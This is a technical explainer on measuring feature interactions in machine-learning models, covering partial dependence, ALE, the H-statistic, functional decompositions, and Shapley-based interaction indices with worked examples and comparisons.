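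Good predictive accuracy does not rule out this error. In a second example, Apley added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. In cross-validation, the networks explained about 97% of the variance, the most possible given the noise. Many of their PD curves were still too inaccurate to show the true effects, while the ALE curves were accurate on all 50 datasets. Cross-validation tests a model only at points like those in the data, so it cannot detect errors in the corners of the feature space that contain no data.

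Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examined what models predict in corners of the feature space with almost no data. They generated an outcome that depends only on x₁, gave x₂ a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and fitted 100 random forests to 200 points each. The forests' contour lines were vertical where there was data, as they should be for a function of x₁ alone, but turned diagonal outside it. A tree has almost no rows with a high x₁ and a low x₂, so its prediction there averages rows from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction falls in between.

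The turn in the contours is an interaction, because an additive function that does not depend on x₂ anywhere along the band of data does not depend on x₂ at all. The forests' predictions depended on x₂ in the corners but not among the data, so the forests contained an interaction that the true function lacks. Neural networks had a different problem, in that their predictions varied much more from one network to the next away from the data.

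Hooker and Mentch prove that PD and ICE curves recover the coefficients of a linear model however strongly its features are correlated. The errors arise when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats one of Hooker's tests on permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values between rows and so creates the same unrealistic combinations. The estimates matched the true values for every model when the features were uncorrelated, but when two features were correlated, the estimates for those two were wrong.

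Herbinger and colleagues point out that H has the same problem because it is built from PD functions. If a model has only two features, H evaluates their PD surface at real rows, where predictions are reliable. But the two single-feature curves it subtracts are averages that include predictions from the empty corners. An error in those curves becomes part of the remainder and looks like an interaction. If there are more features, the surface can be wrong too, because it combines one row's values for the pair with other rows' values for the remaining features.

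### Staying close to the data

An obvious remedy is to average the predictions only over rows whose x₁ is close to the value of interest. Apley calls the result an M plot, short for marginal plot, and shows that it mixes up the effects of correlated features. For x₁ + x₂², the M plot of x₁ shows

x₁ + E[X₂² | X₁ = x₁],

which includes the effect of x₂ because x₂ rises along with x₁. In Apley's tree example, the M plots of the two features looked almost the same. Hooker and Mentch warn against a similar shortcut, averaging only the realistic part of each ICE curve.

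ALE also uses nearby rows, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. Moving x₁ from a to b within one row changes the prediction by (b + x₂²) − (a + x₂²) = b − a, so the x₂² terms cancel before averaging.

Second-order ALE needs data throughout the grid, but correlated features leave much of it empty. In Apley's example, the difference between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.07. If the segment runs from 0 to 1 and the grid is ten by ten, the features differ by at least 0.2 throughout 56 of the 100 cells, and probably none of the 200 rows falls in those cells. More than half of the second-order ALE plot would then use averages copied from other cells. A PD surface has no gaps, but only because the model can make predictions for cells without data.

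### Interactions that imitate main effects

Even where there are plenty of data, correlation makes it hard to tell interactions from curved main effects. The reason is an identity:

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The first two terms on the right are main effects. The third is close to zero whenever the features are nearly equal. For normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best additive function explains 98.9% of the variance of x₁x₂. On such data, a model that consists entirely of an interaction makes almost the same predictions as one with no interaction.

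A product term can also stand in for a squared term. If the outcome is x₁², a multiple of x₁x₂ plus a constant reproduces 90% of its variance when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and 99% when the correlation is 0.99, so a model can easily learn a spurious interaction. Friedman and Popescu argue that analysts who want to draw conclusions from interactions should not report such spurious ones.

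Friedman and Popescu's remedy changes how the trees grow. At each node, an ordinary tree splits on the feature that most improves its predictions. They multiply the improvement by a factor κ, greater than 1, for any feature the tree has already used on the path to that node. Suppose a tree has already split on x₁. Splitting on x₁ again would improve the fit by 100, and splitting on its near-copy x₂ would improve it by 104. An ordinary tree would choose x₂ and create a rule that contains both features. With κ = 1.1, the score for x₁ rises to 110, so the tree splits on x₁ again.

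Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest κ that does not make predictions worse on held-out data, because too large a value would also keep out real interactions. But held-out accuracy is a weak guide when features are strongly correlated, since a model can lose a real interaction between them and still predict almost as well. The method works only for trees and only during training, so it cannot help someone who receives a finished black box. They add that it is less effective when features are related nonlinearly.

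### PD and ALE for the product of two correlated features

The function x₁x₂ also shows how PD and ALE can give different results. If both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, both PD curves are flat, as they are for independent features, so PD attributes the whole function to interaction.

For ALE, the local effect of x₁ is x₂, and among rows with x₁ = z the average of x₂ is rz. Adding up these averages gives rz²/2. After centring, the main effect of each feature is (r/2)(x² − 1), which leaves

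x₁x₂ − (r/2)(x₁² + x₂²)

as the second-order ALE. Apley's paper gives main effects of r(x² − 1) and an interaction of x₁x₂ − r(x₁² + x₂² − 1). Those terms also add up correctly, but they leave out the factor of one half that comes from the integral. The limit r = 1 confirms the factor. The features are then equal, the prediction is x², and the two main effects should add up to x² − 1, not twice that.

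The PD and ALE versions of the interaction differ only by functions of a single feature, so the difference test gives the same result on both. The two methods differ in how much of the joint effect they count as main effects.

The two answers describe different comparisons, so neither is simply wrong. The flat PD curve shows what happens on average if x₁ changes while x₂ is drawn independently of it. The curved ALE shows how the prediction responds to x₁ among rows like those in the data. If r is large and positive, x₂ usually has the same sign as x₁, so raising x₁ usually raises the prediction when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative. Accumulating these local effects gives a parabola. Apley calls the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret main effects alone when there is a strong interaction.

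The choice between PD and ALE matters more for interaction scores. At r = 0.9, the interaction's standard deviation is 1.35 under PD and 0.19 under ALE, although both are 1 when the features are independent. A PD ranking could place this pair near the top, while an ALE ranking could place it well below pairs of uncorrelated features.

### Decompositions for dependent features

The functional decomposition can also take the correlation into account. In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a generalised functional ANOVA that weights every point by how often data occur there, so the empty corners count for almost nothing. Each interaction term must be uncorrelated with every function of either of its features alone, but main effects of different features may be correlated. The additive function x₁ + x₂ therefore keeps x₁ and x₂ as its main effects and has no interaction, as with PD and ALE.

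For x₁x₂, these conditions give each feature a main effect of r/(1 + r²) times (x² − 1). The three methods divide the same function as follows:

| Method | Main effect of each feature | Standard deviation of the interaction at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 1.35 |
| ALE | (r/2)(x² − 1) | 0.19 |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | r/(1 + r²) · (x² − 1) | 0.14 |

The generalised decomposition has the smallest interaction because it assigns as much as possible to main effects. It is also the hardest of the three to compute. Apley objects that it requires an estimate of the joint distribution of all the features, which is unreliable when there are many, and that its terms have to be solved for simultaneously. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues still describe estimating the decomposition for dependent features as a challenge. Hooker and Mentch suggest a simpler alternative, fitting an additive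 model to the black box's predictions. If the fit uses only real rows, it involves no extrapolation, and the part of the predictions that the additive model misses is due to interactions.

Lengerich and colleagues found a practical way to compute the decomposition for tree ensembles. A tree ensemble divides each feature into intervals, so the interaction between two features is a table of numbers. Their purification algorithm works in three steps:

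1. It computes the weighted mean of each row of the table, subtracts it from the row and adds it to the main effect of the corresponding feature.
2. It does the same for the columns and the other feature, and repeats both steps until every mean is zero.
3. It moves the mean of each main effect into the constant.

Any amount subtracted from one term is added to another, so the predictions stay the same. One pass is enough with uniform weights, but correlated weights require more because correcting the columns can undo part of the correction to the rows.

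The weights can change the result considerably. For example, a model might compute the AND of two features that are each equally often 0 and 1. If the features are independent, the interaction is +0.25 where they are equal and −0.25 where they differ. With a correlation of 0.9, it shrinks to +0.025 in the 95% of rows where they are equal and strengthens to −0.475 in the 5% where they differ.

Lengerich and colleagues compared uniform weights, weights equal to the observed frequencies, and the sum of the two. In a model trained to imitate COMPAS risk scores, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the choice changed the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that interacts with many other features. The researchers consider the true distribution of the data the correct choice, but analysts usually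 have to estimate it.

Purification makes the description of a model unambiguous, but it does not recover the process behind the data. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁², but the model has learned x₁x₂ instead. At r = 0.9, weighting by the data moves nearly all of the spurious interaction into main effects, split equally between x₁ and x₂. As a result, x₂ appears to have a main effect, although the outcome does not depend on it.

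### H outside its usual range

H² is a share of variance only if the main effects and the interaction are uncorrelated. When features are dependent, the main effects can partly reinforce or cancel the interaction over the data. Two extreme cases, in which the features are always equal, illustrate this.

In the first example, f = x₁x₂, and both features are 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. The model has an interaction, since the difference test gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The centred PD surface is −½ when both features are 0 and +½ when both are 1. Each centred single-feature PD function is −¼ and +¼ in the same rows, so their sum matches the surface exactly. The remainder is therefore zero in every row, and H² is 0. For two binary features like these, H² is 0 for every model whose predictions vary over the data, because two points aren't enough to detect an interaction.

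In the second case, f = x₁x₂ − 0.25x₁² − 0.25x₂², and the features are −1, 0 and 1 equally often. After centring:

| x₁ = x₂ | PD surface | Sum of single-feature PDs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The squared remainders add up to 2/3 and the squared surface values to 1/6, so H² = 4 and H = 2. The main effects are lowest where the interaction is highest. They cancel half of the interaction over the data, so the joint effect is smaller than the interaction.

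Correlation distorts H well before features become identical. For the product x₁x₂ of two features that are each equally often 0 and 1, H² works out as (1 − r)/(3 − r):

| Correlation r | H² | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the table uses the same model. An analyst who computed H on two populations could conclude that the interaction is much weaker in one of them, even though only the correlation differs. Dropping the denominator does not solve this, because √D also falls, from 0.25 at r = 0 to 0.11 at r = 0.9.

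Gao and Sun's grid with product weights avoids the problem because it treats the two features as independent. H² then always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1/3 for the first example and 16/17 for the second, whatever the correlation. But the grid gives full weight to combinations that never occur, so the score depends more on extrapolation. When features are strongly correlated, an analyst using PD must choose between a score with a stable scale and one that reflects only realistic combinations.

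### Proxy pairs

Correlation can also make a real interaction appear in the wrong pairs of features. Gao and Sun tested this with 20,000 rows in which x₁ and x₂ interact through their product. They added a noisy copy of each, correlated at 0.9 with the original. The other features were irrelevant or had small main effects. If x₃ is the copy of x₁ and x₄ the copy of x₂, the three proxy pairs are x₁ with x₄, x₃ with x₂, and x₃ with x₄, none of which interacts in the process that generated the data.

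Gao and Sun trained two models of the same kind on separate parts of the data. They reported a pair only if both models contained a similar interaction with a strength of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions, the default threshold. With XGBoost and 50 features, they found the true pair together with two proxies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, they found only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

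Comparing two models removes interactions that only one of them has learned from noise. It cannot remove the XGBoost proxies, because boosted trees use the copies in much the same way on every sample. The proxy interactions exist in the fitted models but not in the process that generated the data. When Gao and Sun lowered the threshold to 1%, proxies also appeared in the neural networks' results, so the networks seem to pass on a smaller part of the interaction rather than none.

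The proxies in XGBoost were about one seventh as strong as the true pair. A higher threshold can therefore remove them, but it also removes any real interaction of similar strength. Raising the threshold to 10% of the spread removed almost all the XGBoost proxies, but on a separate set of benchmark functions it also discarded 84% of the real interactions that exceeded the usual 2%.

Gao and Sun suggest that using a different kind of model for the second fit would probably remove the proxies, but also any real interaction that only one kind of model can represent. They have not tested this. Without such a check, an analyst who finds that x₂ interacts with both x₁ and a close copy of x₁ should treat the two results as one finding. The stronger pair is the better guess at the source, but the data may not be enough to confirm it.

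## How is an interaction measured within a single prediction?

H and √D summarise an interaction over a whole dataset, so they can be small even when the interaction strongly affects a few predictions. Suppose an interaction changes the predicted house price by $10,000 in five of 506 neighbourhoods and has almost no effect in the rest. Its √D is only about $1,000. Someone explaining the predicted price in one of those five neighbourhoods needs a score for that prediction alone.

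*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model of mortality in the United States in which blood protein had little importance on average but greatly raised the predicted risk of some people. In the same model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted log-hazard by 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the person. Most of this variation came from an interaction with age, since high blood pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people.

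### Features as players

Most measures for single predictions build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. Each set of features S has a value v(S), which is the expected prediction when only the case's values for the features in S are known. This is the mean prediction when no features are known and the case's actual prediction when all of them are.

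A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction.

For a pair of features i and j, the difference test works on sets instead of feature values:

v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S)

This is the change from adding i when j is already known, minus the change from adding i when j is unknown. The result can depend on which other features are in S. The Shapley interaction index therefore takes a weighted average of this difference over every set S that excludes i and j. With p features, the weight of a set is

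|S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)!

where |S| is the number of features in S. The weights add up to 1, and each possible size of S gets the same total weight. With three features, half the weight goes to the empty set and half to the set that contains the third feature.

Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the features are independent and have a mean of zero.

| Known features | v |
|---|---|
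| none | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 |
| both | 3 |

With only two features, S can only be empty, so the index is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. Adding x₁ changes v by 1 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The same is true of x₂. The two Shapley values already add up to 3, so each includes half of the interaction.

*Explainable AI for Trees* separates the parts in a matrix of SHAP interaction values (SHAP is a widely used method for explaining predictions with Shapley values). Each pair's index is split equally between two cells, and the diagonal holds what remains of each feature's Shapley value:

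| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The four cells add up to 3. The whole interaction is the sum of the two off-diagonal cells, so someone who reads only one will underestimate it by half.

Unlike H, the index has a sign, but the sign is relative to an average case. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that a term c·x₁x₂ contributes c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) to the index, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature means. Even when c is positive, this contribution is negative if one feature is above its mean and the other is below, and zero if either feature equals its mean. In the table of four houses, the index is +25,000 for the big house in a good location and −25,000 for the small house in a good location.

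### What a single Shapley value conceals

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show that a feature's Shapley value is its main effect, plus half of each pairwise interaction involving it, plus a third of each three-way interaction involving it, and so on. These parts can cancel. In their example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and the features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0 even though the model uses x₁.

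In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) arrive at the same formula and conclude that a Shapley value alone cannot show whether a model relies on main effects or on complicated interactions.

Dividing interactions equally matches how people assign credit in simple cases. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports a study in which 33 people divided a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. Some versions of the score added extra points only for certain combinations of symptoms. The participants' typical answers agreed with the Shapley values in all 12 cases, but the models were so small that this is weak evidence of how people would divide an interaction in a large one.

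### Sharing out higher-order interactions

If a model has only main effects and pairwise interactions, the Shapley interaction indices agree on every pair. They differ when three or more features interact, because pairwise scores don't include a separate term for a three-way interaction.

All of these indices keep three properties of the Shapley value. The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, interchangeable features get the same scores, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero. The indices differ on efficiency, the requirement that all the scores add up to the prediction minus the mean. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the 1999 Shapley interaction index lacks efficiency, and later indices restored it in different ways. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values extend the subtraction in the SHAP matrix to interactions among up to n features.

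*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency by adding a rule that an interaction may not contribute to the scores of smaller sets, unless those sets are of the highest order the analyst reports. If the analyst stops at pairs, a feature's own score is v(i) − v(∅), the change from knowing that feature alone, and everything else goes into the pair scores. To compute the score for i and j, the analyst puts the features in random order, applies the difference test to the set of features that come before both, and averages the results over orders.

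*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) treats the problem as a regression. It finds feature scores and pair scores whose sum over each set S is as close as possible to v(S), with an exact match for the empty set and the full set. The paper proves that only one choice of regression weights keeps all four properties.

The function x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with independent mean-zero features, shows the difference. Here v is 1 when all three features are known and 0 otherwise. Suppose Faith-Shap gives each feature a score of a and each pair a score of b. The scores must sum to 1 for the full set, so 3a + 3b = 1 and b = 1/3 − a. The fitted value is a for a single feature and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for two features, while v is 0 in both cases. With three features the regression weights are equal, so the best fit minimises a² + (a + 1/3)², which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

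| Index, up to pairs | Efficient | Three-way term: each pair | Three-way term: each feature | Four-way term: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SHAP interaction matrix | yes | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | yes | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the negative feature scores. If the model adds 1 for each of three features and c for all three together, they would expect each feature to score 1. Shapley-Taylor gives this answer, while the SHAP matrix gives 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (Their paper has 1 − c/3, but that does not follow from the definition they use.)

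Tsai and colleagues reply with an example in which Shapley-Taylor gets the sign of an interaction wrong. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the true values of 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing. It then divides the whole result of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so each gets +0.1, as if people worked better together. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

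Majority voting among three voters is a harder case. The joint effect of two votes minus the sum of their separate effects is +1 if the third vote is missing and −1 if it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, and Faith-Shap also gives 0. Shapley-Taylor puts more weight on small sets and gives 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider 0 a failure because the outcome of a vote depends on combinations. But no single number can show both that two votes reinforce each other when the third is missing and that they can replace each other when it is present.

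Faith-Shap is the natural choice when pair scores should predict what the model does with features missing. Shapley-Taylor suits an analyst who wants each feature's score to be its main effect. If two indices give very different scores for a pair, the model must have higher-order interactions, and pair scores will describe it poorly under any index.

### Marginal or conditional expectations

All of these indices require a separate assumption about the unknown features. With marginal expectations, the unknown features keep their overall distribution in the data, whatever the values of the known features. v(S) is then the partial dependence on the features in S, evaluated at the case's values. With conditional expectations, the average covers only cases that share the known values.

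The choice between marginal and conditional expectations makes a large difference when features are correlated. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At (1, 1), marginal expectations give v = 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With conditional expectations, knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.9, so v is 1.9 for either feature alone. The interaction is then 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8, although the model is additive. The score is negative because the two features carry overlapping information.

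Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with marginal expectations, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap recover the terms of any model whose interactions involve no more features than the index allows. With conditional expectations, this holds only if the features are independent. They also show that each definition of the value function v corresponds to exactly one functional decomposition, and vice versa. Choosing how to treat unknown features therefore also determines what counts as a main effect and what counts as an interaction.

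If expectations are marginal, features are independent and there are no higher-order interactions, a pair's index for a given row equals that row's remainder in the numerator of H². The mean square of the index over the data is the interaction energy D.

Marginal expectations have the same weakness as partial dependence, since they rely on predictions for combinations of feature values that never occur. Hiabu and colleagues note that two models with identical predictions wherever there are data can still get different Shapley values, and that other researchers have used this to hide a model's reliance on protected features such as ethnicity. Conditional expectations avoid unrealistic combinations but give credit to features that the model doesn't use. If f = x₁ in the example above, x₂ still gets a Shapley value of 0.45. Marginal expectations are the better default for finding out which features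 a model combines, because they never show an interaction in an additive model.

Oh measured how much the choice of sampling method matters in random forests by replacing marginal sampling with sampling from similar rows. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the agreement between the two feature rankings was about 0.8 for medical insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated.

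### Exact computation and sampling

A direct calculation needs v for every set of features. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets, and if each value of v is an average over 100 rows, explaining a single case takes about 105 million predictions.

*Explainable AI for Trees* introduced Tree SHAP, a faster method for tree ensembles. The algorithm passes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the feature sets of each size would reach each leaf. For interactions, it computes the Shapley values of all features twice for each feature j, once with j known and once with j unknown. Half the difference between feature i's two values is the matrix entry for i and j. The running time grows with the number of features, trees and leaves and with the square of the tree depth, instead of doubling with each extra feature. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, the paper estimates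 that precise results from sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for Shapley values and more than three years for interactions.

Tree SHAP is exact only for its own definition of v, which uses the same branch-weighting shortcut as gbm's H-statistics. The shortcut therefore also causes errors in SHAP interaction values when features are correlated. Hiabu and colleagues instead compute the marginal decomposition of tree ensembles, and save time by treating each tree separately. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, their method needs 10 averages instead of the 31 for all five features together.

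For other models, an analyst usually has to sample. The Python package *shapiq* (2024) computes interactions of any order and includes several sampling methods. Two of them, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, can estimate the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and, only at the highest order, Faith-Shap. Other methods, such as sampling random orderings of the features, have a separate version for each index.

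Faith-Shap needs fewer evaluations than its rivals because regression uses every sampled set to estimate all the scores at once. Tsai and colleagues counted the evaluations of v needed to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001:

| Data | All sets | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 15 words | 32,768 | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
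| Bank marketing, 17 features | 131,072 | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

Part of the advantage may come from the estimation method, since the comparison used a penalised regression for Faith-Shap and randomly sampled orders for the other two.

In the film reviews, the pair scores captured meanings that single words lack. A language model rated a review containing "never forgot" as positive. Each word's own score was negative, but the pair's score was +0.818 on a probability scale.

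Estimates of v also contain sampling error, which can look like an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a function that consists only of a three-way interaction. When they averaged over too few rows, the function also appeared to have lower-order effects, which disappeared with enough rows. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples.

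### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Integrated Hessians measures interactions using derivatives instead of sets of features. It moves in a straight line from a baseline case, such as one with every feature at zero, to the case in question, adding up the model's mixed second derivatives along the way. It is not a black-box method, because it requires a differentiable model and access to its derivatives. The model must also be smooth, because the second derivatives of a piecewise-linear neural network are zero almost everywhere. For such a network, the user has to substitute a smooth approximation.

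For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians gives a matrix with 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. The entries add up to 3, as in the SHAP matrix, but half of the effect of x₁x₂ is on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries are therefore not directly comparable with SHAP interaction values.

Archipelago needs only the model's predictions. It applies the difference test to each pair twice, first with all other features at the case's values and then with all of them at the baseline, and averages the squares of the two results. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group by how much it changes the baseline prediction on its own. Squaring keeps differences of opposite sign from canceling, so in the majority vote, the differences of +1 and −1 give a strength of 1, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0. However, Archipelago checks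 only two of the many possible contexts, so it can miss a pair that interacts only when the other features are a mix of case and baseline values.

### Different mechanisms with the same score

A pair of features can get the same interaction score for opposite reasons. Oh's August 2026 paper gives an example with two features that are each high half the time. Under an OR rule, the prediction is 1 if either feature is high. When both are high, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because either feature alone would have been enough. Under an AND rule, the prediction is 1 only if both are high. When x₁ is high and x₂ is low, the interaction is also 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, because the low x₂ prevents x₁ from having any effect.

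To tell such cases apart, Oh compares the case with randomly drawn background rows and computes three averages for each feature:

- The standalone effect is the change from putting the case's value of the feature into a background row.
- The in-context effect is the change from restoring that value when all the other features already have the case's values.
- The effect of the rest is the change from giving a background row all of the case's values except this one.

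The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. In both examples, x₁ has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0, so the interaction is −0.25. The effect of the rest is +0.25 under the OR rule, where x₂ duplicates x₁'s effect, and −0.25 under the AND rule, where it does not.

The method then assigns one of six labels:

| Label | How the feature acts in this prediction |
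|---|---|
| Inactive | no relevant effect alone or in context |
| Standalone | about the same effect alone and in context |
| Amplified | a stronger effect in context |
| Redundant | a weaker effect in context, with the other features making up at least half of the loss |
| Gated | a weaker effect in context, without such a replacement |
| Reversed | opposite effects alone and in context |

Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on functions with known mechanisms. The labels were correct in 86% to 88% of cases. Rules that used only the sign and size of Shapley interaction scores were correct in about half, and never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. But the new labelling rules were correct in 88% to 91% of cases when Oh applied them to Shapley scores, including the total score of the remaining features. The improvement therefore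 comes from taking the other features into account, and an analyst who already has Shapley interaction scores can get it without a new estimator.

The labels depend on how large an effect has to be to count as relevant. At the default threshold of 10% of the predictions' standard deviation, labels from fitted models matched those from the true function 95% of the time. At 1%, they matched 60% to 70% of the time.

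In a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, smoking raised the prediction mostly on its own, but the size of its effect also depended on body-mass index. For seven smokers with an index of 30 or more, the interaction added $7,198 on average, while for smokers below 30 it subtracted $8,804. Across four real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of entries with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels. Oh warns that the labels describe which features the model uses, not which are correlated in the data. When one feature was a near-copy of another, XGBoost mostly relied on one of them, and the method labelled the copy inactive rather than redundant in 72% of cases.

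### From local scores to a global ranking

An analyst can rank the feature pairs in a whole model by averaging the absolute values of each pair's local scores, since positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. Like √D, this average is not normalized, so it is in the units of the prediction. In Oh's simulations, it ranked the pairs that truly interacted first every time, while H² often failed to do so in XGBoost models and neural networks.

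However, most of the improvement over H² does not require local scores. Gao and Sun compared rankings of feature pairs from the same XGBoost models. The top 15 included 87% of the true pairs when ranked by Tree SHAP scores, 48% when ranked by H², and 88% when ranked by interaction energy.

Local scores can reveal a three-way interaction that pairwise H and √D miss. For x₁x₂x₃ with independent features of −1 or +1, the PD surface of every pair is flat, so pairwise H is undefined and √D is zero. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is half the product, and its mean absolute value is 0.5. The analyst can see from these scores that the features interact, but could mistake one three-way interaction for three pairwise ones.

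A global average of the local scores also can't be read as a share of the joint effect, as H can, and it again makes rare interactions easy to miss. The interaction worth $10,000 in five of 506 neighbourhoods has a mean absolute score of about $100, compared with a √D of $1,000, because squaring gives more weight to large values. Sorting the pairs by their largest local score, or plotting the scores of every case, makes such an interaction easier to see.

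## How are interactions among three or more features measured?

Three features interact when the interaction between two of them depends on the third. In a house-price model, for example, extra size might be worth more in a good location, but only for new houses. Pairwise scores can miss such an interaction completely. The H-statistic has a version for three features. But the number of possible combinations grows so fast that anyone searching more widely has to assume only a few interactions are large.

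### The three-way H-statistic

The three-way statistic compares the PD function of three features with everything that their pairs and single features can explain:

H²ⱼₖₗ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖₗ − PDⱼₖ − PDⱼₗ − PDₖₗ + PDⱼ + PDₖ + PDₗ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖₗ²

All the functions are centred and evaluated at row i. The three pairwise surfaces contain each main effect twice, because feature j appears in both PDⱼₖ and PDⱼₗ. Subtracting the surfaces therefore removes each main effect one time too many, and adding the single-feature functions corrects this. Each pairwise interaction appears in only one surface, so one subtraction is enough. With four features, the signs alternate in the same way, so the formula subtracts the functions of three features, adds those of two and subtracts those of one.

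Take f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. When all three are +1, the sum in brackets is 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, which is the value of x₁x₂x₃. The sum equals x₁x₂x₃ in every other row too. Each of the three terms of f has a variance of 1, so the three-way H² is 1/3.

### Interactions that cancel on averaging

If the model is x₁x₂x₃ alone, averaging makes all three pairwise surfaces flat, so each pairwise H² is 0/0 and each √D is 0. The total statistic still detects the interaction because both functions it subtracts from the prediction are zero, which makes the total H² of each feature 1. The three-way H² is also 1.

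Exact cancellation requires balanced features. If x₃ is +1 in three quarters of the rows, its mean is 0.5 and the surface for x₁ and x₂ becomes 0.5x₁x₂. The pairwise interaction then accounts for a quarter of the variance and the three-way interaction for the rest. Rules with thresholds usually show up more clearly in main effects and pairwise interactions. If a model predicts 1 only when three features are all "on", and each is on half the time, its variance divides equally among three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Main effects and pairwise interactions therefore account for 6/7 of it. The same rule with eight features has 255 equal terms, of which 36 involve one or two features, so main effects and pairwise interactions account for only 14% of the variance.

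These sums lead to a screening rule. When the features are independent, the numerator of a feature's total H² (as an average over rows) is the combined energy of all its interactions. Subtracting the energies of its pairs leaves the part that comes from interactions among three or more features. For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃:

| Feature | Numerator of the total H² | Energy of its pairs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
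| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The feature x₃ has no pairwise interactions, yet its total interaction is well above zero. Comparing a feature's total with its pairwise interactions requires energies, because each pairwise H² has its own denominator. The comparison must also include every pair containing the feature, since interactions in the pairs that hstats skips by default would otherwise look like higher-order interactions. When features are correlated, the energies do not add up, so a small remainder is weak evidence of higher-order interactions.

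### One figure for the whole model

The *hstats* package also computes a statistic for the model as a whole:

H² = Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ)]² / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

This is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects do not explain. In the example above it is 2/3, because the only main effect is x₁. Computing the statistic requires no extra predictions, since the totals already use all the single-feature functions.

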